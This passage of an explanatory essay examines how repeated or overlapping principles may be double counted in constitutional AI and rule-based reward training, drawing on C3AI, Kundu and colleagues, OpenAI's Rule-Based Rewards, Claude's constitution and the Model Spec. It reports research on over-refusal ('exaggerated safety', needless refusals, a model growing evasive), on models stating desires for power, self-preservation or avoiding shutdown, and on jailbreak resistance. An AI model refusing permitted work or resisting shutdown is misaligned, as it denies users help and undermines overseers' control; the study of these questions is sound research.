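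The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the other data, settings and random seed the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the two models were about equal in mathematics, language understanding and helpfulness. These results don't show whether removing duplicates helped, because only about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. For example, the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, which could explain the lower bias.

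### Keeping 15 of 58 principles

Principles with different wording can also be redundant if they lead to the same choices. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this redundancy in Anthropic's constitution, which they counted as 58 principles. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, choose between two responses in each of 300 conversations, once for every principle. They then built a network with strong links between principles that tended to produce the same choices. They dropped principles that duplicated others, that didn't reliably belong to one cluster, or that had only weak links to the rest. Fifteen remained, so each one's share of the draws rose from 1.7% to 6.7%.

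They fine-tuned one model with the full list and another with the short one.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
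| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The model trained on the short list did clearly better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and about as well on everything else. Removing redundancy may not explain the improvement, because the selection also removed principles for being unstable or poorly connected. The comparison also has no third model trained on 15 principles picked at random, so a shorter list might have helped regardless of which principles it kept.

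Another result makes the gain harder to interpret. A judge compared each fine-tuned model's responses with the original model's, using each of the 58 principles in turn. The model trained with the long list won only 45.5% of these comparisons, and the one trained with the short list won 45.9%. Dropping 43 principles hardly changed how well the model followed the whole list. This could be because those principles were redundant, or because neither model had learned to follow most of the principles.

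In this method, researchers can record whether a principle picked the response that people preferred or, without human judgements, whether it picked the first response. Kyrychenko and colleagues say that the choice doesn't affect the analysis, but in general it does. Suppose two principles each pick the preferred response 80% of the time and make independent errors. Their correlation is 0 if researchers record matches with human preferences, but 0.36 if they record picks of the first response, because the principles agree whenever both are right. Shen and colleagues' whitened weights have the same problem with raw scores. The effect is small in these data because the principles matched human choices only 57.8% of the time on average, and at that accuracy the spurious correlation is about 0.02.

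The low accuracy is itself a limitation, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a better judge, some of the 58 principles might turn out to differ more than they seemed to.

The wording of a principle may matter as well as its meaning. Across a larger pool of 185 principles, positively worded ones, such as a request for the most reliable response, had 27% higher odds of matching human choices than negatively worded ones. The researchers compared different principles, not two wordings of the same principle, so this only suggests that restatements of a principle can lead to different choices. If they do, merging them affects which responses are chosen as well as how often the principle is used.

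### Nine versions of one idea

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a constitution whose nine principles are all ways of asking which response is better or less risky for humanity. Repeating this idea can't increase its share of the comparisons, because every comparison already uses it.

The repetition is meant to make the preference model more robust. Earlier work had found that drawing from several principles did this better than using the same one for every label. The nine wordings are best seen as pieces of evidence about one quality, and they help most if the feedback model doesn't misread them all in the same way.

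The researchers compared this general constitution with a specific one that targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, with four principles for each. In the cleanest comparison, both preference models learned from the same prompts and responses, and only the principles differed. The model trained with the general constitution was slightly worse at detecting the targeted traits. It was weakest on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. It did better than the other model on ordinary harmful content, which neither constitution was written to target. The general principles seemed to work only in the largest preference model, with 175 billion parameters.

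A constitution that states a single general principle has little room for double counting in its text. But the feedback model must then decide what is good for humanity and how much each consideration matters, which Kundu and colleagues regard as a significant drawback. If that model counts dishonesty once as a wrong and again as a harm, a reader can't detect this from the constitution.

The tests in this study overlap too. The study averages results over nine sets of questions, including one on the desire for survival, one on the desire not to be shut down, and two on keeping options open. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the sets aren't conceptually independent. The average may therefore count a model's improvement on one of these tendencies twice.

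They also suggest judging each pair of responses by every principle and averaging the results, but left this to future work because of the computation required. Each label would then no longer depend on which principle was drawn at random. Repeated principles would still get extra weight, because five restatements among 16 principles would make up 31% of the average.

### Weights fitted to a ranking

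OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards are a true weighted sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, define the reward as

total reward = reward model's score + w1·φ1 + w2·φ2 + ... + wn·φn

Each φ is a feature of the response. Some features are a grader model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it is judgmental". Others represent whole classes of response, such as the ideal response to a request that calls for a refusal, which refuses, doesn't comply and isn't judgmental. The feature for this class is the product of the probabilities of the relevant statements, so it can represent an interaction that the separate features can't.

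The same statement can therefore enter the score twice, once alone and once as part of a class. If the researchers had set every weight by hand, this would be an obvious risk of double counting. Instead, they generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response containing the forbidden material. They ranked these according to the written policy and chose the weights that minimised the average of this penalty over pairs of responses:

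max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better response)

The penalty is zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

Suppose two refusals differ only in that one is judgmental, and the reward model scores the judgmental one 0.5 higher. A feature for being non-judgmental then needs a weight of at least 1.5 to give the better refusal a lead of 1. If someone adds an exact duplicate of the feature, the two weights only have to add up to 1.5, so 0.75 each is enough. Setting both to 1.5 by hand would give a total of 3. Fitting the weights also accounts for overlap with the reward model. If the reward model scored the better refusal 0.5 higher, a total weight of 0.5 would be enough.

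The formula implies that fitting absorbs redundancy, but Mu and colleagues didn't measure this. The penalty rules out a combined weight that is too small, but it rules out one that is too large only if the excess makes the lead in some other pair too small. In the example, two weights of 1.5 would also have no penalty. Fitting therefore protects the order of the responses in the data, but it doesn't determine how much each feature counts relative to the others.

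If two features always agree in the data, the fit also can't determine how to divide the weight between them. Weights of 5 and −3.5 also add up to 1.5, and they would give absurd rewards as soon as training produced a response with only one of the features.

The method worked well overall. In a human evaluation, 97.3% of responses from the model trained with it contained nothing unsafe, and the model avoided needless refusals on 97.0% of the requests it should have fulfilled. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The comparison covers the whole system, including the rules and the generated data, so it can't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

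### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). The constitution it published in January 2026 is instead an explanatory document of more than 35,000 tokens, as Willison notes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that the document mostly sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh in "more holistic judgments". It also contains a few hard constraints that Claude should never break, such as a ban on giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution ranks some priorities and distinguishes strong duties from weak ones, so it doesn't leave everything to case-by-case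 judgement.

The hard constraints work like vetoes, so other considerations can't outweigh them, no matter how many apply or how often the document repeats each one. The rest of the document doesn't assign points. A model that weighs a case as a whole can, at least in principle, notice that two passages describe the same consideration and count it once.

The explanations in a written constitution help identify double counting. Whether honesty and avoiding harm count the same thing twice depends on why honesty matters, and an instruction to choose the more honest response doesn't include the reason. Anthropic tries to explain the reasoning behind its guidance, and its summary describes high standards of honesty separately from the weighing of values involved in avoiding harm. If the text gives honesty a value of its own, counting both is correct.

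Repeated emphasis could still have an effect. A reader who meets the same idea in ten places may reasonably conclude that it matters more than one mentioned once, and a language model may respond similarly. Sometimes the author intends this, but the conclusion is mistaken if the idea recurs only because it is relevant to many topics or takes longer to explain. Finding out whether repetition affects Claude's behaviour in this way would require studying the trained model as well as reading the constitution.

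### The Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, relies more on priority. OpenAI (2025) says its overarching goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict, so it gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, in a system it calls the chain of command. The levels are root, system, developer and user, according to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university reference page that links to a version from December 2025.

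With an ordering of this kind, some repetition that would change the result of a weighted sum has no effect. Suppose a developer tells a model to discuss only cooking, and a user asks six times for help with a tax return. If the developer's instruction had a weight of 5 and each request a weight of 1, the sixth request would bring the user's total to 6, and the model would help with the tax return. Giving the developer's instruction a larger weight would only increase the number of requests needed. Under the chain of command, the developer's instruction takes priority however many times the user asks.

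The order between levels can't settle a conflict between two instructions at the same level, however, so repetition could matter there. It also can't determine which of two answers is clearer or more useful when both stay within the developer's limits. Repetition doesn't change the order itself, but training has to teach the model to apply it, and a trained model may still fail to do so, for example by giving way to a persistent user.

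### How training can bring the weights back

Even if a document assigns no weights, some of its ideas can count more than others in training. According to Fortune, Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training, but this description doesn't specify how much of the document the model considers at a time. If it drew passages at random, an idea with more passages would come up more often, as in 2022. If it considered the whole document each time, repeating an idea could affect training only by emphasising it.

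The mix of training examples also matters. Kundu and colleagues trained two preference models on the same comparisons, based on the nine principles about humanity, but added an equal number of human judgements about helpfulness to the second model's data. A model trained with rewards from the first preference model became evasive and steadily less helpful as training went on, while one trained with rewards from the second became more helpful and avoided the evasiveness.

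Mu and colleagues varied the mix less drastically. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for help changed the balance between unsafe answers and needless refusals. They also added prompts about self-harm, which the model should decline with empathy, raising their ratio to prompts that call for help from about one to four to roughly one to one. The style of these refusals improved, and the other safety measures didn't get worse. A larger share of the examples can therefore act like a larger weight, but it may also just give a model more practice at something it does badly.

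Double counting can return most directly through a grader that adds up scores. Suppose a developer turns a constitution into a rubric with three checks on honesty ("says nothing false", "creates no false impression" and "doesn't deceive the user") and one on kindness, each worth 1 point. A comforting lie to a grieving user loses 3 points, while a cruel but truthful answer loses 1. The rubric therefore gives honesty three times the weight of kindness in this case, although the constitution may not specify that weighting. This example is hypothetical, and neither Anthropic's constitution nor the Model Spec calls for such a grader.

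A direct test of repetition would compare two versions of one constitution, one that restates a principle several times and one that states it once and adds enough neutral text to match the length. Researchers would train a model on each version and compare the models on prompts where that principle conflicts with others, since repetition should make little difference elsewhere. *C3AI* comes closest to this test, but it changed the content of the list along with the amount of repetition. For a long document like Claude's constitution, an easier first step would be to give both versions to the same judge and count how many of its choices change.
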